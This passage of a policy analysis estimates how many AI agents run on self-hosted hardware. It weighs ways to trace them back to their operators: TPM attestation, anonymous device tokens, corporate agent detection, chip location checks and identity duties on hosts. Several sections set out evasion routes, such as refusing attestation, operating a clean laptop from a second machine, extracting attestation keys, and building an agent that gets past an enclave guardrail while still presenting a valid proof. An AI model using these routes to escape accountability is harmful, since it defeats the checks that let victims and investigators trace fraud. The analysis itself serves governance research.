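Researchers can scan the internet for computers that respond to language model requests. Many people run models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it is on. If the owner changes this setting and the router lets the traffic in, a scanner can connect to the program and list its models. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such computers in 130 countries over roughly ten months. Nearly half had models set up to call tools, an ability that agents need.

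This number leaves out everyone who kept Ollama's default setting or used other software. It also includes rented servers, and it may count one home computer several times if its internet address changed. A model that can call tools isn't necessarily part of an agent. The scan shows that self-hosting is common, but it gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of agents running on home computers.

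Download figures are much larger. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen models had reached 700 million downloads on Hugging Face. But downloads may not match the number of computers running the models, because a company's automated systems may download the same model every time they start a new server, and a home user may download it once and copy it to several computers. Many of the files also end up on rented machines, which belong to arrangement B.

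Figures for agent software count agent programs but don't show where their models run. OpenClaw, a free agent program that people can install on their own computers, became popular in January 2026. By early February, more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it, and a Censys scan on 31 January found more than 21,000 copies reachable from the internet. Many OpenClaw users connect it to a commercial model such as Claude, so a company still receives their agents' prompts and may have the users' names.

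Even a good count of machines would not show how much work they do. If all 175,000 computers in the Ollama scan were as busy as the home server with two RTX 5090s, they would process about 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a single inference host, processes slightly more. Most of the exposed computers are probably much less busy, which suggests that home machines handle a small share of the text that models process.

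Even a small share of the tokens could come from many agents, because an agent that sends a few messages a day uses very little computing. If the laptop buyer keeps his model's default settings, no scan will find it, and his agent will add at most one download to a total of hundreds of millions.

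## Identity checks built into chips, devices and operating systems

Someone who runs an agent on a laptop at home doesn't rent a machine or buy a model's output from a provider. A government could instead place the duty to check identity on the companies that make the equipment, such as chip makers and operating system developers. There are few of these companies, and many of their products can already prove to an outside party what software is running on them.

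### How a computer proves what it is running

Attestation, which a cloud customer can use to prove what a server is running, also works on a PC. The signed statement usually comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or part of the main processor. Microsoft has required one for Windows 11 since 2021, so most recent PCs have it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains the standard procedure. Applied to the laptop buyer, it would run as follows:

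1. The manufacturer sets a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate confirming that the chip is genuine.
2. As the computer starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The TPM combines each hash with the value already in its register.
3. The trading site sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The TPM signs the nonce and the register's value.
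4. A verifier, which can be a separate company, checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce. It then compares the register's value with the value that approved software would produce.
5. The trading site reads the verifier's result and decides whether to accept the buyer's message.

The register follows a simple rule:

New value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and their order. Software that loads later can add to the register but can't restore an earlier value without restarting the computer.

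Sokolov tested the procedure with a simulated TPM and added a hash of the agent's recorded action to the signed statement. The verifier accepted a correct statement and detected when Sokolov changed the model's fingerprint, replayed an old statement or attached a false record of the action. Because the TPM was simulated, the test doesn't show how well a real chip would resist tampering by its owner.

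An ordinary PC's start-up measurements also reveal little about agents. They cover the firmware and the first parts of the operating system, but the buyer may start his harness an hour later. The operating system can measure programs that start later, but if the harness is a script, the system may record only the general-purpose program that runs it.

An enclave, an isolated area that the operating system cannot read, allows a narrower measurement. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes how a remote party can confirm that an enclave is running specific, unmodified code. Home computers offer few enclaves that can be used this way. Apple's Secure Enclave protects keys and fingerprints but doesn't run other companies' programs, and Intel dropped its SGX enclaves from mainstream PC processors around 2021.

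In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested attestation on OpenClaw agents using a rented Amazon server. Their enclave ran a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages and actions against safety rules. Users could verify that the guardrail had run before they received a reply. The check caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail, the attestation or the reply.

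The enclave made the agents about a third slower on average. It also needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. To keep the developer's agent private, the system loaded it after the measurement. A malicious developer could therefore design an agent to get past the guardrail and still show a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety.

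### Why attestation can't expose an unwilling agent

Attestation is most useful to an operator who wants others to trust an agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent with a valid credential may be running a compromised model on a tampered machine. An honest laptop buyer could use attestation to rule this out, provided the laptop measured the right programs.

A swindler can choose not to send a statement. The trading site can reach the TPM only through software on the swindler's computer, and that software can ignore the request. The site then receives an ordinary message from a home connection, which might come from a person using an old browser.

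The site could refuse every visitor who doesn't supply a statement, but a swindler with two computers could still get in. The swindler would run the agent on a workstation and have it operate an unmodified laptop through a device that imitates a keyboard and mouse. A video cable would carry the laptop's screen image back to the agent. All the laptop's measurements would be correct, because the agent isn't running on it.

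The owner can also attack the chip itself. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the attestation keys of Intel's enclaves, which would have let them sign false statements. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft. But unlike a cloud customer, an owner at home has physical access to the hardware and can keep working on it indefinitely. Sokolov notes that attestation still requires trust, because the verifier has to rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator.

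### Tokens that vouch for a device without naming it

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, let iPhones and Macs show a website that they are genuine Apple devices. Websites can use them instead of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. Apple checks the device and its account, and a separate company called the issuer signs the token.

The issuer uses a blind signature, so it signs the token without seeing it. Suppose the token is a number *m*. The issuer has a public key consisting of *N* and *e*, and a secret key *d*. The device picks a random number *r* to disguise the token. All the calculations keep only the remainder after division by *N*:

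Device sends: m × rᵉ

Issuer returns: (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r

Device divides by r: mᵈ

The middle step works because the issuer chose its keys so that raising a number to the power *e* and then *d* gives back the original number. The result, *mᵈ*, is a valid signature on *m* that anyone can check with the public key. When a website later shows the issuer this token, the issuer can't tell which device requested it.

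If the laptop buyer's agent operates the browser on his Mac, it can obtain tokens just as he would. A token is therefore evidence of a genuine device, but not of a human user. It also doesn't help an investigator, because the system is designed to keep the website from learning whose device it was.

Tokens can still make large operations more expensive. Suppose a trading site requires one token for each new account, and the issuer gives each device at most ten tokens a day. A swindler who wants to open 5,000 accounts in a day would need 500 devices, which would cost $100,000 at $200 per second-hand phone. The limit would not affect the laptop buyer, who needs only one account.

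### Controls on company computers

Operating systems can look for agents directly. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes containment, identity and manageability for agents as basic parts of Windows. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced tools that let organisations find local agents on employees' computers, starting with OpenClaw and later covering programs such as GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

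The tools work through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's devices. According to Microsoft's documentation for the preview version, an administrator who turns on detection sees the name and type of each computer with OpenClaw, its operating system and the time of its last scan. The organisation can then look up which employee has the computer. If the administrator blocks OpenClaw, the policy takes 15 minutes to 8 hours to reach the organisation's devices.

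Microsoft's *Local AI Agent Baseline* shows how crude the blocking can be. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. The baseline includes two firewall rules that stop Node.js from opening outgoing connections if it is in either of two standard folders. The rules would not apply to a copy in a different folder, but they could stop a web developer's ordinary programs from connecting. Microsoft warns that the baseline's settings may not stop every way of running an agent and may block other software.

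More strictly, an organisation can require agents to run only in environments it controls. Cloud Wars, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft Execution Containers let IT departments confine local agents to an isolated Windows environment. If the organisation also prevents employees from installing other software, it no longer has to recognise every possible agent.

These controls suit a bank or a hospital, which owns its computers and can discipline employees who evade the controls. They don't reach people who buy and administer their own laptops. Microsoft could build similar detection into every copy of Windows, which would probably find many people who run OpenClaw with its default settings. But a scammer could evade detection by renaming or modifying the program, or by installing Linux.

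### Registering buyers of graphics cards

A government could require shops to record the buyer's name and the serial number for each powerful graphics card they sell, much as some countries require buyers of SIM cards to show identification. The register might help police find the owner of a stolen card, or show that one person had bought fifty cards.

It would not help trace the message about a laptop, because the message doesn't contain a serial number. Even if the card signed every text the model produced, the harness could copy the words and leave out the signature. A car's number plate works because people can see it on the road, but the people an agent contacts can't see anything about its owner's graphics card.

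The register would also become inaccurate as people sold used cards privately, unless the law required them to report every sale. It would have to cover computers without a separate graphics card too, since some have enough shared memory to run capable models.

### Location checks and licences for data-center chips

The proposals for controls on chips that have advanced furthest are meant to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sold abroad. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose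 approval was needed. The act had not become law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, gives a good idea of how the act would work, although the final version may differ. The amendment would give Commerce a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Inspections, declarations by trusted American companies or electronic location checks could all meet the requirement. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

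An electronic check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

0.005 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,000 km of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign its answer with its own key, or the smuggler could leave a different computer in Singapore to reply. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, says this method can locate a chip to within a country. That is precise enough for export controls, but not for finding the buyer's address.

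Chip companies and supporters of the act disagree about whether it is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) also mentions demonstrations on those chips.

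Nvidia has since weakened the industry's objection. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their data-center GPUs are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors.

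None of this applies to arrangement D. Huizenga's text does not cover chips in the United States, and it does not require mechanisms on exported chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for AI data centers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says a draft of the bill explicitly excluded consumer hardware. Without that exclusion, a definition based only on speed could have included gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which is fast enough that the United States restricted its export to China in 2023.

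Foster wants to go further. According to Reuters, his original plan would have prevented chips from starting up without a valid export licence. Newsroom America reports that he now intends to propose licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip can connect. Huizenga's text, by contrast, does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch to disable chips remotely.

An operating licence would work like a customer check for people who own their machines. If it covered gaming cards, the government would know who was responsible for every working card. It still would not know which cards ran agents, and it could not trace a seller's complaint to a particular licence.

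### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to make consumer graphics cards detect an unwanted use. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, and later added limiters to other new cards.

Nvidia soon published a driver that accidentally removed the mining limit on the RTX 3060. Programmers then found ways to recover most of the lost speed on other cards, and by May 2022 mining software could run at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter soon afterwards. Cards sold before 2021 never had it.

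The limiter probably made some cards less attractive to miners for about a year, so an imperfect control can have some effect. But Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect because it was a single, publicly known calculation that ran day and night and used memory in a distinctive way. A limiter could not reliably distinguish an agent from a chatbot, so it would have to slow down all language models or miss many agents.

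Slowing the card would also hinder an agent much less than it hurt miners, whose income depended on speed. At half the speed measured on an RTX 3090, the laptop buyer's model would generate 22 tokens a second. A 100-token message to a seller would take between four and five seconds instead of just over two.

### Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal

In 2023 engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way for websites to request proof from a browser that it was running on a genuine, unmodified device. A third party, such as the maker of the operating system, would check the device and sign the result. The engineers wanted to help websites detect fake accounts, advertising fraud and automated visitors.

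Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and many developers objected. They feared that websites would turn away people with unusual browsers, modified devices or free operating systems, and that a few large companies would decide which software counted as genuine. Critics also expected websites to use the checks against ad blockers. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and said it would pursue a narrower version for media inside Android apps.

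Google's engineers considered a safeguard called a holdback, in which the browser would refuse a small share of requests for proof, even on a genuine device. If the share were 5 percent, a site that turned away everyone without proof would lose 50,000 of every million honest visits. Few businesses would accept that, so sites would have to keep admitting visitors without proof. They would then also admit a scammer's agent, because they could not distinguish it from an honest visitor whose browser had withheld proof.

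Apple's tokens do a similar job and survived, probably in part because websites mostly use them to let visitors skip a puzzle, which people without a token can still solve. Chrome is also the most widely used browser, so websites would have had more reason to make Google's checks compulsory.

### Privacy and control over one's own computer

Supporters of built-in checks can point out that people already accept game consoles that run only approved programs and some banking apps that don't work on modified phones. Device checks would also cover people whom no cloud company can identify, and they could protect honest owners by revealing that someone had tampered with their agent.

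Unlike a console, a PC lets its owner write and run a new program without anyone's permission. An agent's harness can be a short script, and its model is a file of numbers. To reliably stop unregistered agents from running, the operating system would have to block every program that an approved company had not signed, including programs students write for homework and scientists write for experiments. The companies that approve programs could also use this power against competitors.

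Privacy is harder to protect here than in a scheme that only checks whether a device is genuine. A permanent identifier would let investigators trace an agent, but websites could also use it to track the owner across sites. Apple's blind signatures prevent websites from doing this, but for the same reason they also prevent investigators from tracing the agent. A compromise would be an encrypted name that only a court could decrypt, but someone would have to hold the key, and a government could later change the rules for using it.

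Voluntary attestation avoids most of these drawbacks, since an honest buyer can use it where it helps and switch it off elsewhere. The case for making it compulsory on home computers is much weaker. A compulsory rule would restrict everyone, but a determined fraudster could get around it with a second computer, an older one or one from a country without the rule.

### Machines people already own

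Any new requirement would apply only to new hardware unless owners agreed to install an update. There is no reliable count of home machines that can run a capable model, but a rough estimate can be made by assuming that 35 million desktop graphics cards and 23 million Macs were sold each year from 2021 to 2026, in line with typical industry estimates. The shares of these cards and Macs with enough memory to run such a model are guesses.

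| Hardware | Sold in six years | Share with enough memory | Capable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards | 210 million | 30% with at least 12 GB | 63 million |
| Macs | 138 million | 12% with at least 24 GB | 17 million |

This gives about 80 million capable machines. Halving both shares would lower the total to 40 million, and doubling them would raise it to 160 million. The estimate leaves out gaming laptops, older cards and PCs that run models in ordinary memory. Some of the machines have security chips, but none has a control that forces an agent to identify its owner.

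Suppose half of any group of machines goes out of use every five years. About 54 million of the 80 million would still be in use today. If lawmakers and manufacturers needed three years to introduce the new controls, people would meanwhile buy another 39 million or so capable machines without them. Allowing for those that go out of use, about 68 million would remain when controlled machines first went on sale:

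After 5 years: 68 ÷ 2 = 34 million

After 10 years: 68 ÷ 4 = 17 million

After 15 years: 68 ÷ 8 = 8.5 million

People who wanted to avoid the controls would have a reason to keep old machines longer or buy them second-hand, so the real decline might be slower. Old hardware also becomes more useful as developers release better small models. The RTX 3060, which went on sale in February 2021, can run Qwen 4 35B-A3B, a model released almost six years later.

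## How many agents each kind of host can reach, and how users move between them

New hardware controls would take many years to reach most home machines. Until then, identity duties can cover only agents that use a host, and they fail if the customer gives a false name or nobody can trace an agent's action to an account.

### A formula for reach

Reach is the share of all agents whose actions an investigator could trace to the right person or company through a host's records. To calculate it, multiply three numbers for each type of host and add the results:

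Reach = sum of (share of agents × chance that the account identity is true × chance of linkage)

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and they classify agents by where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Share of agents | True identity | Linkage | Contribution to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model over an API | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.315 |
| Open-weight model at an inference host | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
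| Rented GPU | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| Decentralized network | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.00025 |
| User's own hardware | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All agents | 1.00 | | | 0.407 |

Reach is about 41 percent, and closed models account for more than three quarters of it. Perfect identity checks at every company that rents out GPUs would add only two percentage points, while raising linkage for closed models from 0.7 to 0.8 would add four and a half points. The zeros for users' own hardware leave out internet providers' records.

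If half the agents in the first four rows moved to their users' own hardware, each of those rows would contribute half as much. Reach would fall to about 20 percent, and 57.5 percent of all agents would run on machines without a host.

This assumes that the agents that move are a random sample, but people who gave a host a false name have more reason to leave. These people run about 23 percent of all agents in the example. If all of their agents moved and no others did, reach would stay at 41 percent, because none of those agents contributed to it. A regulator who looked only at hosts would see the share of truthful accounts rise to 100 percent and might wrongly conclude that the duty had identified the swindlers.

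Multiplying the two chances also assumes they are unrelated, but people who give false names probably also tend to hide their traffic. If the two failures overlapped as much as possible, reach before any users moved would be 51 percent.

### Which numbers have data behind them

Much data exists only for the shares, and it mostly covers tokens, not agents. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used OpenRouter's records to show that the proportion of tokens in responses ending in a tool call rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later. But OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens, and its customers may use open-weight models more than other people do.

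*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that open-weight models received about 15 percent of spending on OpenRouter but accounted for roughly three times that share of usage. In the example, open-weight models run 29 percent of the agents that use either a closed model or an inference host. That percentage falls between the paper's two figures, but neither measures the number of agents.

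Estimating the number of agents from token counts requires a guess about how many requests each agent makes. OpenRouter processed 371 trillion agentic tokens in the first 27 days of September 2026, and an agent request used 48,282 tokens on average. That suggests about 285 million requests a day, which could come from 2.8 million agents making 100 requests a day each or from 285,000 agents making 1,000.

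The share on home hardware is even less certain. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year, looking for computers that ran Ollama and accepted requests from strangers. They found 152,137 addresses in total but only about 13,250 on an average day. A scan that adds up addresses over many months, like the one that found 175,000, can therefore greatly overstate how many machines are running at once.

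Xu and colleagues could classify 43 percent of these machines' addresses by their registered names. Of those, 57 percent belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 22 percent to home or telecom connections. "Self-hosted" models therefore often run on rented servers, which belong in the third row of the table. The scan can't determine the true ratio of rented to home machines, however, because home routers usually block requests from outside.

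The probabilities that an account has a true identity behind it and that a host can link an agent to the right account are both guesses. Model companies report how many fraudulent accounts they find in particular operations, but not what proportion of all accounts is false. Researchers could estimate the probability of linkage by running harmless agents at many hosts under the researchers' own names, sending each host a complaint, and counting how often the host found the right account.

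### How many agents fit on one graphics card

The laptop buyer can easily move a single agent to a home computer, but an operator with a thousand agents has to work out how many can share a machine. Several agents can share a graphics card through batching, which lets the card use each parameter it reads from memory for several requests at once. However, the agents' contexts soon fill that memory.

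*TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues, 2026) measured how many agents one GPU could serve, using a sparse model of 30 billion parameters. Each token of context took 96 KiB of memory, so an agent with 50,000 tokens needed 4.6 GiB. With the model loaded, an Nvidia H100 had room for about six such agents. When up to 20 agents shared the card, it processed only four to nine requests at a time, while the other agents ran tools or waited their turn.

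A gaming card has less room. On a 32 GB RTX 5090, a 4-bit version of the model might take 18 GB and other software 2 GB, leaving 12 GB:

12 GB ÷ 96 KiB per token ≈ 122,000 tokens

That is enough for two coding agents with 50,000 tokens each, or twelve bargaining agents with 10,000. But agents don't need the card all the time:

Agents per card = requests that fit at once ÷ share of the time each agent needs the card

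One card can serve about four coding agents if each spends half its time running tests. A bargaining agent might write 200 replies a day at ten seconds each, which would use the card 2.3 percent of the time. By the formula, one card could serve about 520 such agents, or about 250 if the operator keeps half the capacity free for busy hours.

To finish twelve 400-token replies in ten seconds, the card has to generate 480 tokens a second in total. This seems achievable, since the home server with two RTX 5090s generated 141 tokens a second for each of eight simultaneous requests, or about 560 tokens a second per card.

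While an agent waits for a seller, its context can be kept in ordinary memory or on a solid-state drive. In Jaiswal and colleagues' tests, loading 5 GiB from a drive took 1 to 2.5 seconds. A bargaining agent's context is about a fifth of that size, so no seller would notice the delay.

Coding agents return much sooner and delay one another. In a test described in *EfficientAgent* (2026), each GPU had 5 GiB of ordinary memory for stored contexts. The server had to discard 79.2 percent of the stored pieces before the agents needed them again, then recompute them. Waiting behind other agents lengthened the typical gap between an agent's turns to nine seconds, 14 times the agent's own time between calls.

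Some agents use too much memory to share a GPU. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) estimates that a single session's context can take up nearly all of a GPU's memory.

### What a thousand agents need

Suppose a complete machine with one RTX 5090 costs $4,000 and draws 0.8 kilowatts. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, use an American electricity price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A thousand agents would then need:

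| | Bargaining agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per machine | 250 | 4 |
| Machines | 4 | 250 |
| Power | 3.2 kW | 200 kW |
| Purchase price | $16,000 | $1 million |
| Electricity for 30 days | $276 | $17,280 |

A spare room can hold enough machines to run a thousand bargaining agents. A large house might have 10 kilowatts to spare, enough to power twelve machines that together run 3,000 bargaining agents or 48 coding agents. The twelve machines would give off as much heat as six or seven portable heaters.

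A workshop with a 100-kilowatt supply could run 125 machines, enough for about 31,000 bargaining agents or 500 coding agents. Beyond roughly that size, the operator needs industrial power, cooling and people to replace broken parts, so a data center becomes hard to avoid. The operator could still own the machines and rent only space and electricity, which is called colocation. The data center would have a record of the customer, but a duty that applied only to rented computing might not cover the data center.

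Large operators can save money by running models on their own hardware instead of using a host. Knoop and Holtmann tested three gaming cards, rented through Vast.ai, with four open-weight models. Electricity cost $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, 40 to 200 times less than cheap commercial APIs charged. At 30 million tokens a day, the hardware paid for itself in under four months. At one million a day, it could take almost ten years, so someone with one modest agent saves little by buying a card. A person who already owns a gaming PC pays only for the electricity.

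Maintenance is another reason to stay with a host. In May 2026 SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent used open models, but only 51 percent of those ran them in production, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models. Developers often complained about deployment, scaling and upkeep, but seldom about the models' performance. Some of them probably use inference hosts, which would handle much of this work.

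These obstacles limit individual operators much more than the population as a whole. If OpenRouter's agentic traffic is also about 2 percent of the world total, agents use about 690 trillion tokens a day. The home server with two RTX 5090s processed 226 million tokens in a day, so about 1.5 million such servers could handle half the world's agentic tokens, though they would be running smaller models. Millions of people with one or two agents each could therefore move to home hardware without anyone building a data center.

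### How cheaper inference moves the limit

As models become more efficient, an operator can run more agents of the same ability on the same machine. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Part of this fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models and adjusted for falling hardware prices, and found that the price still fell by a factor of about three a year.

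A home user gets this last improvement by downloading a newer model. If a card could serve three times as many equally capable agents each year, the limit would move quickly:

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines needed for 1,000 coding agents | 250 | 84 | 28 | 10 |
| Coding agents in a house with 12 machines | 48 | 144 | 432 | 1,296 |

After three years, a thousand coding agents would fit in the house. But the rate could be much slower. Among the least capable models that Gundlach and colleagues examined, prices fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year, and at that rate the operator would still need 51 machines after three years. A model that needs less computation may also still need just as much memory for its context.

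Users may also want more capable models three years later. The total cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. An operator who always wants a model close to the best may need as many machines as before. The limit changes mainly for jobs of fixed difficulty, such as haggling over second-hand laptops.

Hosts may also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests. It also estimates that supply is growing three to four times a year and demand about ten times. A shortage would give users a reason to run their own models, though it could also make graphics cards harder to buy.

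### What happened after hosting takedowns

Nobody has measured how agents move when hosts start checking identities. The closest evidence comes from cases where internet companies or police shut down services that criminals relied on.

McColo was a server company in California whose customers included the controllers of botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that the company's two internet providers disconnected it on 11 November 2008 after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reports that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60 percent. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 percent, partly because some people counted spam only after their filters had removed most of it.

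Four days later, McColo reconnected through a reseller for only a few hours, but the botnets resumed sending spam during that time. eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* reports that two of the botnets soon found new control servers, while Srizbi, which had once sent half of all spam, stayed down. Spam returned to its old level within four months, according to Martin (2009) in *Spam levels recover*, although one expert had predicted that it would not do so without Srizbi. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87 percent of the regions sending spam sent less for a time, but that the number of sources kept growing.

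Police have tried something similar with booters, websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a small fee. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the FBI's seizure of 15 such sites in December 2018 and found that attack traffic fell only temporarily. One site quickly reopened at a new address.

A larger campaign began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) combined four sets of attack records with the web traffic to the seized sites. Twenty-five of the booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back.

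| Action | Fall in activity | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection of McColo, November 2008 | About 60% of attempts to deliver spam | Four months |
| Seizure of 15 booters, December 2018 | Temporary fall in attack traffic | About six weeks |
| Seizure of 48 booters, December 2022 | 20 to 40% of attacks worldwide | Six weeks at most |
| Seizure of 11 booters, May 2023 | Little or none | Not applicable |

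Even the 2022 figure may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The booters that returned had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business or that customers found other ways to attack.

### How agents differ from spam and booters

The comparison works best for open-weight models at inference hosts, because customers can switch hosts as easily as a booter's owner can buy a new domain. Pressure on a few hosts would probably work only briefly if others offered the same model without checks. Many of McColo's botnet controllers had already moved there from Atrivo, a host that had gone offline a few weeks earlier, and some later moved towards Russia.

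People who stay may also become harder to detect. At the internet provider that Clayton studied, one filter had rejected up to 900,000 emails a day because they were sent to addresses that didn't exist. After McColo was disconnected, it caught only about 50,000 a day. The careless spammers had disappeared, and the filter was much less useful against the rest. If a host developed an agent detector before an identity rule took effect, the detector might lose accuracy in the same way.

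Closed models are different because users cannot take the model with them when they move. A spammer can install the same control software in another country, but someone who leaves Claude for a model that runs on a gaming card has to accept one that is roughly a year behind. That matters much more to people whose work needs the best models than to the laptop buyer.

An identity duty also leaves the service running, so honest agent users can show identification and carry on, whereas all of a booter's customers lose access when the police seize it. Most agent users are doing nothing illegal, so a much smaller proportion would probably leave. The duty would also continue after the first six weeks, so the recovery times in the table can't predict how long its effect would last.

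An agent that moves to its owner's workstation is harder to follow than the botnet controllers were, because investigators have no next hosting company to check. After Atrivo went offline, investigators could look for the controllers at McColo, and after McColo at the next host.

### Careless, ordinary and determined operators

Reach varies widely between operators, which the average doesn't show. A careless operator uses whatever is convenient and makes no effort to hide. An ordinary operator avoids trouble but won't spend much time or money doing so. A determined operator expects an investigation and prepares for it. The following numbers are again illustrative and combine all types of host.

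| Operator | Share of agents using a host | True identity | Linkage | Reach | Hosted agents that move home | Reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 41% | 20% | 33% |
| Determined | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% | All | 0% |

Vu and colleagues' records suggest that carelessness is common even among people who break the law. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized booters came through a public proxy or VPN that the researchers could recognise, and none came through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. One customer's software kept requesting attacks from a site months after police had seized it. Such people might well give a host their real name and card number.

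Ordinary users seem to respond to inconvenience and fear. Three quarters of the addresses that contacted the seized booters visited only one of them. Vu and colleagues also describe a British campaign that showed warning advertisements to people searching for booters. It cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those elsewhere kept rising. The effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. An identity check might also discourage some casual fraud with agents, and unlike the advertisements, it would be permanent.

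The booter owners who stayed in business through both rounds of seizures were much more persistent. The police seized nine booters twice, and these typically returned 27 hours after the second seizure. By then, their owners typically needed only an hour to get a newly registered domain working. An operator this persistent can move a few agents to a home computer in an afternoon.

Leaving a host is harder for determined operators with thousands of busy agents. At today's efficiency, a thousand coding agents need 250 machines and as much electricity as a small factory, and the machines still run weaker models. Such an operator may prefer to stay with a host and use false names, as Moonshot did with Claude.
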